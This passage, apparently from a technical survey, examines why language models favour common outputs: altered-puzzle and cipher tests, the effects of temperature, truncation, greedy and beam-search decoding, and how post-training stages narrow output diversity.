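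Later results suggest that the gap between common and rare ciphers has nearly closed for the best reasoning models. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested prompting methods by having 18 models decode seven-letter words at all 25 shifts, again at temperature 0. When simply told to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right, GPT-4o 80%, and OpenAI's o3-mini between 94% and 98%, depending on how long it was set to reason. Even if o3-mini made no mistakes on the common shifts, it must have averaged at least 98% on the 22 rare ones at its best setting. GPT-4's score of under 3% is not a fair baseline, because it was decoding whole sentences, which are harder than single words. All the words were also high-probability strings, so the test did not measure whether improbable answers are still harder.

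Errors on altered puzzles have been more persistent. Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each slightly so that the answer was obvious. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 79.4% of the originals and only 17.5% of the easy versions. The figures for o3, a stronger reasoning model from 2025, were 87.6% and 74.2%. In about a fifth of cases, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong answer with reasoning nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution.

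The difference between scores on the original and altered puzzles exaggerates reversion, though, because memory of the original raises the score on the original as well as lowering the score on the altered version. For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues made a fairer comparison by rewriting the easy version with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. In one puzzle, for example, the chameleons became football fans. If familiar wording misleads a model, it should do better on the rewritten version.

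| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version, familiar wording | Easy version, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model tested did better with the new wording. The last two columns differ by 19 points for GPT-4o and by 5 points, or about three of the 64 puzzles, for o3. This is good evidence that familiar wording pulls models towards the stock solution, but weaker evidence that the pull has almost disappeared in o3. Two language models wrote the first drafts of the new versions, which may have been worded a little more clearly than the originals.

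*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best of the 11 models were close to perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions, where they often repeated the stock solution. Prompting the models to reason in a more structured way helped, but they still did worse on the altered versions. The best of the five small open models, from the Qwen 2.5 family, got at most half the answers right.

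*The Riddle Riddle* (2026), the most recent of these tests, shows that a model can be misled by a puzzle it hasn't seen before. It compares genuine riddles with plain questions written to look like riddles. Nine current models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the plain questions, where they tended to look for a clever answer although the literal one was correct. The format seems to act as evidence about what kind of answer will follow. It wasn't the only influence, since the models reasoned more literally about the plain questions than about the riddles. Memorization also inflates the gap between the two scores. Given the first 40% of a riddle, models could reproduce the rest nearly word for word in up to 43% of cases, and the models that recalled more riddles also solved more.

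Researchers choose all these puzzles because they expect models to fail on them, so the failure rates can't be generalized to ordinary use. In at least one test, models showed no measurable preference for the familiar answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that each had several valid solutions, including the original. If memory of the published solution guided the models, they should have given it more often than expected, but the differences for three models were +0.5, −0.1 and +0.6 percentage points, with margins of error of about 5 or 6 points. The models may never have seen these puzzles, which would explain the result. But they agreed with each other on a favourite solution in 119 of 144 comparisons, and only a third of those shared favourites were the original solution. The study attributes such favourites largely to the order in which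 models search for an answer. So models can converge on an answer that isn't the common one in their training text.

### An effect of the objective, or of incomplete learning

McCoy and colleagues attribute these errors to the goal of next-word prediction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) agrees, describing them as reflecting "the nature of the specific objective they were optimized for". The output-probability effect persisted in o1-preview even though its developers had also trained it for something else, which supports this reading. However, McCoy and colleagues also expect any system that models text to be sensitive to the probability of text, and any system that learns from statistics to be sensitive to the frequency of tasks. Next-token prediction would then be one of many possible sources of the effect.

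The alternative explanation is that the errors come from incomplete learning and will disappear as models improve. McCoy and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation for ciphers, because the prior affects the answer only while the likelihood is noisy. In the "chanted" example, if the model read the letters well enough to favour the right word by 100,000 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, that word's probability would rise from 9% to 99% with the prior unchanged. A model that minimised the loss would give nearly all its probability to the correct decoding, however strange the sentence, provided that coded messages in the training text come with correct decodings. The near-perfect scores of o3-mini on rare shifts fit this explanation well.

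For altered puzzles, by contrast, the common answer may be the correct prediction. If the standard solution follows a changed number in 83% of documents, further pretraining will only bring the probability a model gives that solution closer to 83%. Getting the altered answer reliably requires stronger evidence in the prompt, or post-training that teaches the model to answer the question as written instead of continuing the document. Either of these, or better reasoning, could explain why o3 does so much better than GPT-4o, and tests on finished assistants can't distinguish between these explanations.

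The two readings also overlap, because learning distinctions that matter only in rare text lowers the loss the least. As models improve, errors should become limited to rarer tasks and harder examples before they disappear. The o1-preview results show no gap on the ordinary versions of the sorting and cipher tasks but a clear gap on the harder versions, which fits this pattern.

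## What greedy decoding, beam search and low temperature do to a distribution

In the altered chameleon puzzle, the model correctly assigned the standard answer a probability of 83%, but greedy decoding produced that answer every time. A decoding rule can therefore make an accurate model's output entirely mode-seeking without changing the model.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* splits decoding into transforming the next-token distribution and then drawing a token from the result. Plain sampling skips the transformation. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on the most likely token, so the draw always returns that token.

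### Temperature and greedy decoding

If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $q_i$, a temperature of $T$ changes it to

$$q_i^{(T)}=\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k q_k^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power of $1/T$. In the running example, A is 3.5 times as probable as B. At temperature 0.5, it is $3.5^2$ times as probable, or about 12 times.

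| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 81.4% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 90.7% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The rarest continuation loses the largest fraction of its probability. At temperature 0.5, A's probability rises by about 30% of its original value, while C's falls by more than 80%. At temperature 1 the formula leaves the distribution unchanged, so if a fine-tuned assistant keeps repeating itself at that temperature with no tokens excluded from sampling, the decoding rule isn't the cause.

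Greedy decoding distorts the distribution more when the next token is less predictable. It moves all the probability of the other tokens onto the most likely one, so if that token has probability $q_{\max}$, the total variation distance between greedy output and the model's own distribution is $1-q_{\max}$. The table shows this for contexts with two possible continuations.

| Likelier continuation, in the model | At temperature 0.5 | Under greedy decoding |
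|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 100% |
| 51% | 52.0% | 100% |

Greedy decoding barely distorts the model's distribution where the context makes one next token almost certain, as in the second half of a rare surname. Most of the distortion occurs where writers make different choices, such as which adjective to use or how to open a story.

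Low temperature and greedy decoding differ most near a tie. A temperature of 0.5 hardly affects a 51/49 split, which greedy decoding turns into 100/0. With two continuations, this temperature has its largest effect when the likelier one has a probability of about 75%, which it raises by only 15 points.

### Cutting off the tail

Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced an alternative that they called nucleus sampling and that many people now call top-p. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$. If $V$ is the set of tokens kept, each of them gets a new probability of

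$$q_i'=\frac{q_i}{\sum_{j\in V}q_j}$$

In the running example, top-k with $k=2$ removes C and leaves A with 77.8% and B with 22.2%. Top-p with a threshold of 0.8 does the same. A threshold of 0.95 changes nothing, because A and B together reach only 90%.

Truncation multiplies the probability of every token it keeps by the same factor, so A is still 3.5 times as probable as B. Under top-p this factor is at most $1/p$, or about 1.05 for a threshold of 0.95. Top-k has no such limit. Suppose a story needs a first name and the model considers 1,000 names equally likely. With $k=40$, each surviving name becomes 25 times as probable as before, and the other 960 never appear. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a small $k$ can make text bland in contexts like this, while a large $k$ lets in unsuitable tokens where only a few would fit.

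Top-p also removes some words that people use. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that exactly matched the 35 listed continuations of "There are now rumblings that" would lose three of the eleven words that occurred only once.

Small cuts at each step also compound over a text. If top-p with a threshold of 0.95 removed a full 5% of the probability at every step, only 0.6% of 100-token samples drawn without top-p would contain none of the removed tokens. Top-p would make each of those texts about 170 times as probable.

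### The likeliest token and the likeliest sentence

In the invented sentences about the door, greedy decoding missed the most common ending, "red", because it chose "dark" and then "green".

Beam search looks further ahead by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible next token and keeps only the most probable results. The number it keeps is fixed and is called the beam width. With a width of 2, it would keep "dark" at 60% and "red" at 40% after the first step. The best extension of "dark" is "dark green" at 20%, so beam search would return "red".

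| Ending | Training text | Sampling at temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding | Beam search, width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 40% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| dark green | 20% | 29% | 100% | 0% |
| dark blue | 15% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| dark grey | 15% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| dark brown | 10% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the most common sentence rarer in this example. The program sharpens each token's distribution separately, so at the first step "dark" rises from 60% to 69% and "red" falls from 40% to 31%. Sharpening the probabilities of complete sentences instead would have raised "red" to 63%. Whether a low temperature favours a common sentence can therefore depend on how that sentence and the alternatives divide into tokens.

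Beam search can miss the most probable text because it may discard the right beginning too early, but it finds probable text efficiently. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) compared beam search with random sampling on an English-to-French model. For each sentence, 200 translations from beam search covered 22.4% of the model's probability on average, while 10,000 random samples covered 24.9%.

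### The likeliest text and typical texts

If each word in a 100-word text is independently common with probability 60% or rare with probability 40%, the most likely text contains only common words, because swapping a common word for a rare one lowers the probability by a third. Greedy decoding and beam search would both find this text. Its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5\times10^{-23}$, so sampling would almost never produce it.

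Any particular text with 40 rare words is about 11 million times less probable than the text with none. But there are about $1.4\times10^{28}$ texts with 40 rare words, and together they make up 8% of all samples. About 97% of samples contain between 30 and 50 rare words. A decoder that searches for the most probable text would therefore output no rare words, even if the model gives rare words exactly the right share.

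*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) connects this to typicality in information theory. The information content of a text is minus the log of its probability, and its average over samples is the entropy. In the example, samples cluster around the entropy of about 67 nats, while the likeliest text has only 51.

Readers seem to prefer text that is about as probable as a typical sample from the model. In *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* (2022), Meister, Wiher and colleagues used several decoding methods to generate stories with a version of GPT-2 and news summaries with another model, and collected ratings of more than 3,000 texts. The information content of the best-rated stories and of human-written stories clustered around the model's entropy. The worst-rated stories tended to have much less information, meaning the model assigned them much higher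 probability than its typical output. Meister and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Greedy decoding and beam search often produce repetitive stories, so the raters may have disliked the repetition rather than the high probability itself.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is not the most likely text because people avoid stating the obvious. That may well be part of the explanation for real language, but the same gap between typical texts and the most likely one appears in the example of 100 independent words, where nobody is trying to be informative.

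### Translation models under different decoders

Researchers can measure a decoder's effect by keeping the model fixed and changing only the decoding rule. Many of these experiments involve translation, where human translations provide a baseline and beam search was long the standard method.

Ott and colleagues ran a test much like the running example. They chose ten words in the target language and replaced every occurrence in the training data with one of two substitutes, in proportions they controlled. They trained a new model on the altered data and counted how often its translations used each substitute.

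Sampling closely matched the true rate at every setting. Beam search was far off, using the first substitute too rarely when its true rate was 50% or less and too often when it was higher. Because the researchers set the rates themselves, this is unusually clear evidence that the model learned the proportions and that beam search amplified the more common word.

On 300,000 sentences from the training set, beam search also overused frequent words and underused rarer ones. Samples had roughly the same word frequencies as the human translations, except for extremely rare words.

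These models didn't match the data perfectly, though, because their samples varied too much. Ott and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of translations of the same sentence with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared words and phrases. From English to French, two human translations scored 44.5 on average, while two samples from the model scored 28.6. From English to German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2.

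This extra variety may come from label smoothing rather than cross-entropy. Label smoothing changes the training targets by moving a little probability from the correct token to all the others. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) attribute the variety to it in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, though Ott and colleagues do not mention using it. When Roberts and colleagues trained models with and without label smoothing, samples from the smoothed models were always further from human translations, but most of the difference disappeared with beam search.

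Roberts and colleagues also sampled from their fully trained models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and compared the results with beam search. At temperature 1, the frequencies of words and phrases differed from those in human translations about as much as two sets of human translations differed from each other. Lower temperatures and beam search increased the difference. A simple classifier could distinguish beam-search translations from human ones with more than 60% accuracy, but it couldn't distinguish samples from human translations.

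Their pronoun counts show that beam search erred toward the more frequent pronouns. The German word "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you", so it is more common than "er", which means "he". In translations into German, beam search raised the share of "sie" relative to "er". In translations into English, where male pronouns were more common in the training data, it raised the share of male pronouns.

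A more dramatic result from the same study may overstate the effect of beam search. Where the human translation contained "she", sampling reproduced it 35% of the time and beam search only 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. To compare systems with equal BLEU scores, Roberts and colleagues sampled from a fully trained model but used beam search on a model trained for only a single pass over a third of the training data. The less trained model probably distinguishes contexts less well, and it might have used "he" too often under any decoder.

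Eikema and Aziz extended the comparison to languages with little training data. They trained models without label smoothing to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then compared translations of 6,000 held-out sentences for each language pair. Samples were reasonably similar to human translations in length, vocabulary and word order. Beam search translations differed more from the data on nearly every measure and were usually too short.

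They also drew 1,000 samples from the model for each input and checked whether the beam-search translation appeared among them. For the held-out sentences, it appeared for between 54% and 92% of inputs, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala text from a different source, it appeared for between 5% and 8%. Users translating that text would therefore usually see an output that the model generates less than about once in 1,000 samples.

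Sentence structure shows a similar effect. Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024), in *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, compared how often human and machine translations kept the grammatical structure of the source, using a million sentences in each of three language pairs. From English to French, human translators kept it for 37.9% of the words analysed, and beam search kept it for 44.7%. From English to Chinese, the figures were much closer, at 21.2% and 22.6%. When Luo and colleagues sampled from the same models instead, the translations kept the source structure less often than the human ones did, which they suggest is due to label smoothing.

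The increase under beam search was largest for structures that human translators kept 40% to 50% of the time. It shrank as that rate approached 0% or 100%, as expected, because greedy decoding and beam search can change little when the choice is nearly certain. But beam search also increased literal translations where they were uncommon in the human data. Luo and colleagues conclude that this bias differs from the usual amplification of frequent patterns and suspect that the design of translation systems causes it.

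Mode-seeking decoding may explain part of the increase more simply. A structure with a 30% share can still be the most probable single choice if the other 70% is divided among many alternatives. The decoder would then choose it too often, even though most translators don't use it. Their results don't show how much of the increase this would explain.

### Stories and articles

Translations have to follow the source sentence, which limits how far a decoder can go wrong. Holtzman and colleagues tested a more open task, in which GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, continued the opening of a web page for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding method.

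They measured the output's perplexity under GPT-2 itself. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make each token as hard to predict. They also counted passages that ended in a loop, meaning the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
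| Top-p, threshold 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% |
| Top-k, $k=40$ | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Top-k, $k=40$, at temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far more predictable than human writing. Plain sampling produced text that was less predictable than human writing, because sampled text drifts. Combining top-k sampling with a temperature of 0.7, which was common at the time, also made the text much too predictable.

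Greedy decoding produced the most common words more often than human writers did, as the popular argument predicts. Holtzman and colleagues calculated a Zipf coefficient, which measures how steeply word frequency falls from the most common words to rarer ones. It was 0.93 for both human text and plain samples and 1.00 for greedy text. The coefficient is a weak test on its own, though. Beam search scored 0.94, close to the human value, but a full plot of its word frequencies looked very different from the human one.

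The loops are harder to reconcile with the idea that likely text is average text. Given a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university until the passage ended. Hardly anyone writes like that, so such text should be rare in the training data. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it is repeated, so a decoder that always takes probable tokens can get stuck repeating it. Greedy decoding can therefore favour common words at each step and still produce a passage unlike anything in the corpus.

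Holtzman and colleagues found that the same trained model produced human-like word frequencies under sampling but overused common words under greedy decoding. This suggests that the decoder causes the overuse. They nevertheless give a version of the popular argument, writing that models trained with the standard word-by-word objective "are forced to favor the lowest common denominator".

Greedy decoding may not always simplify language. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) compares the frequency of grammatical features under greedy decoding and top-p sampling. Under greedy decoding, the passive voice was more than twice as frequent and relative clauses were about 1.4 times as frequent. Both are fairly complex structures, but they may have been the most probable choice in context. The comparison used GPT-2, and its baseline was truncated sampling rather than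 the model's full distribution.

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and from translation systems built between 2018 and 2024, all small by 2026 standards. The arithmetic applies to a model of any size, but the amount of distortion depends on how certain the model's predictions are. Where the context settles the answer, a better model should put more of its probability on that answer, so greedy decoding changes little. Where writers would choose different words, even a perfect model would have to spread its probability over those choices, and greedy decoding would still discard all but one.

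### The case for likelihood-seeking decoders

People use these decoders because plain samples are often worse. When Roberts and colleagues switched a fully trained model from sampling to search, its BLEU score rose by 14 points. Eikema and Aziz scored translations with METEOR, another measure of agreement with a human translation. On text from outside the training sources, beam search averaged 28.6 and single samples averaged 22.4.

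Scores like these favor mode-seeking, just as someone who earns a point for each correct guess does best by always guessing A. Human judgements are less open to this objection. Ott and colleagues asked three professional translators to compare beam-search translations with human ones without knowing which was which. From English to French, the translators preferred the beam-search version 46% of the time and the human version 42%. From English to German, they preferred the human version 80% of the time.

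Eikema and Aziz tried to keep translation quality without searching for the mode. Their method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws 30 samples and picks the one most similar to the others on average. This raised the METEOR score from 22.4 to 28.8, slightly above beam search. It also protects against occasional bad samples, such as an empty translation, which resembles none of the others. But a good translation with unusual wording would also score poorly, so the method is likely to favour common wording to some extent.

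In beam search, wider beams find more probable translations, but beyond a certain width the translations get worse. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) showed in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model's most probable output can be terrible if its training data contains a few bad examples. The decline in quality is therefore not necessarily a sign of a faulty model, though researchers have often taken it as one.

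Suppose that a scientific paper could have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and that a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good abstract has a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/2^{100}$ and each bad output a probability of $\epsilon/10$. A bad output is the mode whenever

$$\frac{\epsilon}{10}>\frac{1-\epsilon}{2^{100}}$$

which is true once $\epsilon$ exceeds about $7.9\times10^{-30}$. If one example in a trillion were bad, sampling would almost never produce a bad output, but a search for the likeliest text would always return one. With only 20 possible good outputs, as for a short sentence to translate, more than a third of the data would have to be bad. A bad output can win because it is always the same, while the good ones share their probability among an enormous number of alternatives.

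Real translation data contains such errors. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of their training pairs, the translation was mostly a copy of the source sentence. In English-to-French translation, greedy decoding produced copies 2.6% of the time, and beam search with a width of 20 did so 3.5% of the time. The first word of a copy is improbable, so a narrow beam usually discards it. After about three copied words, the rest is almost certain, so a wide beam that has kept the copy ranks it highly. In tests by Roberts and colleagues, sampling at temperature 1 produced copies at nearly the same rate as in the training data.

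Yoshida and colleagues used an exhaustive search to find the exact modes of several models, meaning their most probable responses to given prompts. For LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, the mode was an empty response for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. LLaMA-7B had not been trained to follow instructions, which may have made empty modes more likely. But the mode was also empty for 16% and 7.7% of the prompts in two versions that had been trained to do so. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty asked for a fact with only one correct answer.

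Other results also fit the explanation that there are so many good outputs that each has little probability. In a Chinese-to-English translation model, the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence got longer, yet the empty translation was more often the most probable output. Longer sentences have many more possible translations, so the probability of each one falls even faster. In his dissertation, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), Yoshida argues that the same reasoning applies to any model that defines a distribution over texts.

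These findings undermine a literal reading of the popular argument. A chatbot that produced the single most likely text would often return an empty response. Greedy decoding and narrow beam search usually do not find that text.

Yoshida and colleagues also describe a kind of noise that harms sampling but not the search for a mode. If the training data were excellent 100-word stories in which each word had a 10% chance of being misspelled, a sample from a perfect model would contain about 10 misspellings, and only about one sample in 38,000 would contain none. The most probable story would have no misspellings, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. Low temperature and truncation also help, because they make rare mistakes rarer, along with rare word choices.

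If bad modes come from a few repeated errors, a search that excludes those errors should find better text. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by looking for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens. For a translation model and a story model, these outputs were almost always fluent once the length allowed a complete sentence. The researchers then steered beam search with classifiers that estimated whether an output would have the desired properties. The results were more probable than those of ordinary beam search, and human raters judged them better. This kind of search still looks for the most probable acceptable text, so it loses the variety that sampling keeps.

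## Why fine-tuned assistants repeat themselves even when sampled

Fine-tuned assistants still repeat themselves a great deal under plain sampling, and decoding can't explain that repetition. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times, at temperature 1, for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of the calls.

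Another test used prompts that described a distribution and requested a single draw from it. When the prompt specified A 70% of the time and B 30%, all 200 answers were A. Swapping the percentages switched the answer to B, so the instruction did affect the output, but the answers still didn't vary. On some of these prompts, the top answer's log probability was more than 14 nats above the runner-up's, making it over a million times as probable. Reducing that gap to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

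GPT-4o described the target distribution much more accurately than it sampled from it. When Jang and colleagues asked for all the probabilities in one answer, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for repeated single draws.

These prompts test whether a model can follow an instruction to randomise, not whether it matches text. People also have favourite "random" numbers, so a model that copied people perfectly would not choose numbers uniformly either. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning requires a comparison with the base model.

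### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Jang and colleagues made this comparison in three model families, using five target distributions and 200 draws for each. The table gives the average distance from the target.

| Family | Base model | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not good samplers either. Each missed both of the uneven five-option targets by more than 0.20, and on the 70/30 target the fine-tuned Llama was closer than its base model (0.02 against 0.15). But on average, fine-tuning made every model family worse. Public descriptions of the Mistral model mention only training on example answers, so training on human preferences can't be the whole cause.

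To test whether more training of any kind would have the same effect, they checked a version of Qwen2.5 given further pretraining on trillions of tokens but no instruction tuning. Its distance was 0.17, slightly better than the ordinary base model's. They also added different amounts of the fine-tuning update to a base model's weights. For OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the distance rose from 0.24 with none of the update from training on example answers to 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 125% of it.

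West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found the same pattern in random number generation, games such as rock-paper-scissors, and creative writing. When generating random numbers, fine-tuned models picked 7 disproportionately often, and in some game situations their next move was almost completely predictable. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

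Fine-tuned assistants also repeat themselves when answering ordinary questions. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) sampled answers to 120 open-ended prompts at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. The largest group typically held 38% of the answers from the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and 97% of those from the fine-tuned version. When they asked the fine-tuned model "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 answers opened with the same framing and differed only in the factors they listed.

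The gap between 38% and 97% is probably somewhat too large, because the grouping method counts answers as the same if they share a template, even when the content differs. The two figures may also come from different numbers of samples, since the study reports eight samples per prompt for this comparison and no share of eight samples equals 97%.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show which stage of post-training narrowed the output. The developers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after each stage, which let Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) study the stages separately in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics to story writing.

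Olmo 3 models go through up to three stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, rewards the model's own answers, for instance when a program finds them correct. Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before answering, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and the RL-Zero models skip the first two stages.

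Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt. They used a separate network to turn each final answer, without any reasoning text, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They measured semantic diversity as the average distance between these lists.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
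| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

All percentage changes are relative to the base model's diversity. Another measure estimates how many really different answers the 16 samples contain. This number fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished assistants, and to 1.3 for Think on one set of school mathematics problems.

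Think lost nearly everything at the first stage, whereas Instruct lost a good deal at the second, even though both used the same sequence of methods. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found a stricter version of Instruct's pattern in other models, with supervised fine-tuning preserving diversity and preference optimisation reducing it. So no single method accounts for the loss in every model.

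Karouzos and colleagues sampled from every model at temperature 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95, which sharpens the output. To check whether this mattered, they reran the base model at its recommended settings, temperature 1 and a threshold of 0.7. Semantic diversity was 11% lower at the study's settings than at the recommended ones, which is small next to a loss of 62%. But they did not rerun the fine-tuned models, and neither setting is plain sampling, since a threshold of 0.7 also cuts off a lot of probability.

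Using the same sampling settings for every model doesn't remove the problem, because a low temperature can magnify a difference between two models. Suppose a base model is split 50/50 between two answers and fine-tuning makes the split 75/25. The chance that two samples differ falls by a quarter, from 50% to 37.5%. At temperature 0.6, the base model's split stays at 50/50 but the fine-tuned model's becomes 86/14, so the chance falls by more than half. The Olmo 3 percentages may therefore overstate how much the models themselves changed. The results of Jang and colleagues and of Ahmed and Elafifi, measured at temperature 1, are better evidence that the models themselves became less varied.

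Reasoning before answering might also have narrowed the range of Think's answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making Think answer without reasoning. They report that no task regained diversity, but the diversity score roughly doubled on the three summarisation tasks. On one of them it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Those summaries were also much worse, so the extra variety may have been mostly error. The score changed little on the other tasks.

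### Supervised fine-tuning on narrow data

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the loss is again lowest when the model matches the distribution of its training data. If the example answers to a certain kind of question are A 95% of the time and B 5%, a model that fits them perfectly will return A in 95% of samples. If A made up only 70% of the answers in the pretraining text, the model now returns A more often than that text did, but only as often as the fine-tuning data does.

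Think learned from about 2.3 million examples whose answers all came from two related reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that these answers covered only a small range, which Think reproduced. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the two models' answers would be so similar. Both models had also been through post-training, which may be part of the reason.

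Instruct's next stage of training is better evidence about the loss. Its supervised fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model, not the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources. On a typical task, it recovered 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. A loss that favoured common answers should have narrowed the model further. Skobelev and colleagues' experiments, in which fine-tuning on human answers restored human levels of variety, also fit the explanation that the data, rather than the loss, caused the narrowing. However, Karouzos and colleagues note that the recovery also reflects how a collapsed model responds to retraining, and they did not vary the data alone to test its effect.

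Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested another prediction of this account, that when the fine-tuning data are narrow, models that fit them more closely should produce less varied text. They had models write stories that began "Once upon a time" and measured the entropy of eight features, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. Across model sizes and training settings, the models with the lowest loss on held-out fine-tuning data wrote the least varied stories. Training on more examples reduced variety further.

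This could also explain why larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger official fine-tuned versions generally wrote less varied ones. A larger model can match both its pretraining text and its fine-tuning data more closely, and only the pretraining text is diverse.

Springer and colleagues then kept the same loss but changed which text it applied to. During pretraining, they put a short description of each document's topic and contents in front of it. During fine-tuning, the model still saw such descriptions but was not trained to predict them, so it kept the range of subjects it had learned in pretraining while learning how to write a good answer about each. When generating text, it first wrote a description and then an answer to match. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between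 ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Cross-entropy training can therefore produce an assistant with varied output, as long as it doesn't also teach the model the narrow range of subjects in the fine-tuning examples.

A fine-tuned model can still become narrower than its data if it memorises a small dataset that has only one example answer per prompt. But memorisation favours whichever answer the dataset contains, whether that answer is common or rare.

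### A preference for familiar wording

Some parts of post-training favour typical text, partly because people prefer it. Skobelev and colleagues cite the paper that introduced a prompting method called verbalized sampling (Zhang et al., 2025). It found that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More data won't remove this "typicality bias", because a reward model that predicts annotators' choices perfectly will have learned the bias too.

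To see what such a reward does, let $\pi_0$ be the model before reward training and $r(y)$ the reward for a response $y$. A common objective is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Now define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

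where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best possible model is $\pi^*$, the starting distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. If every response has the same reward, $\pi^*$ equals $\pi_0$, so the penalty alone doesn't favour common text. Otherwise, whether the model shifts toward common text depends on the reward.

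A simple way to represent typicality bias is to add $\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$ to the reward. For responses of equal quality, the formula then becomes

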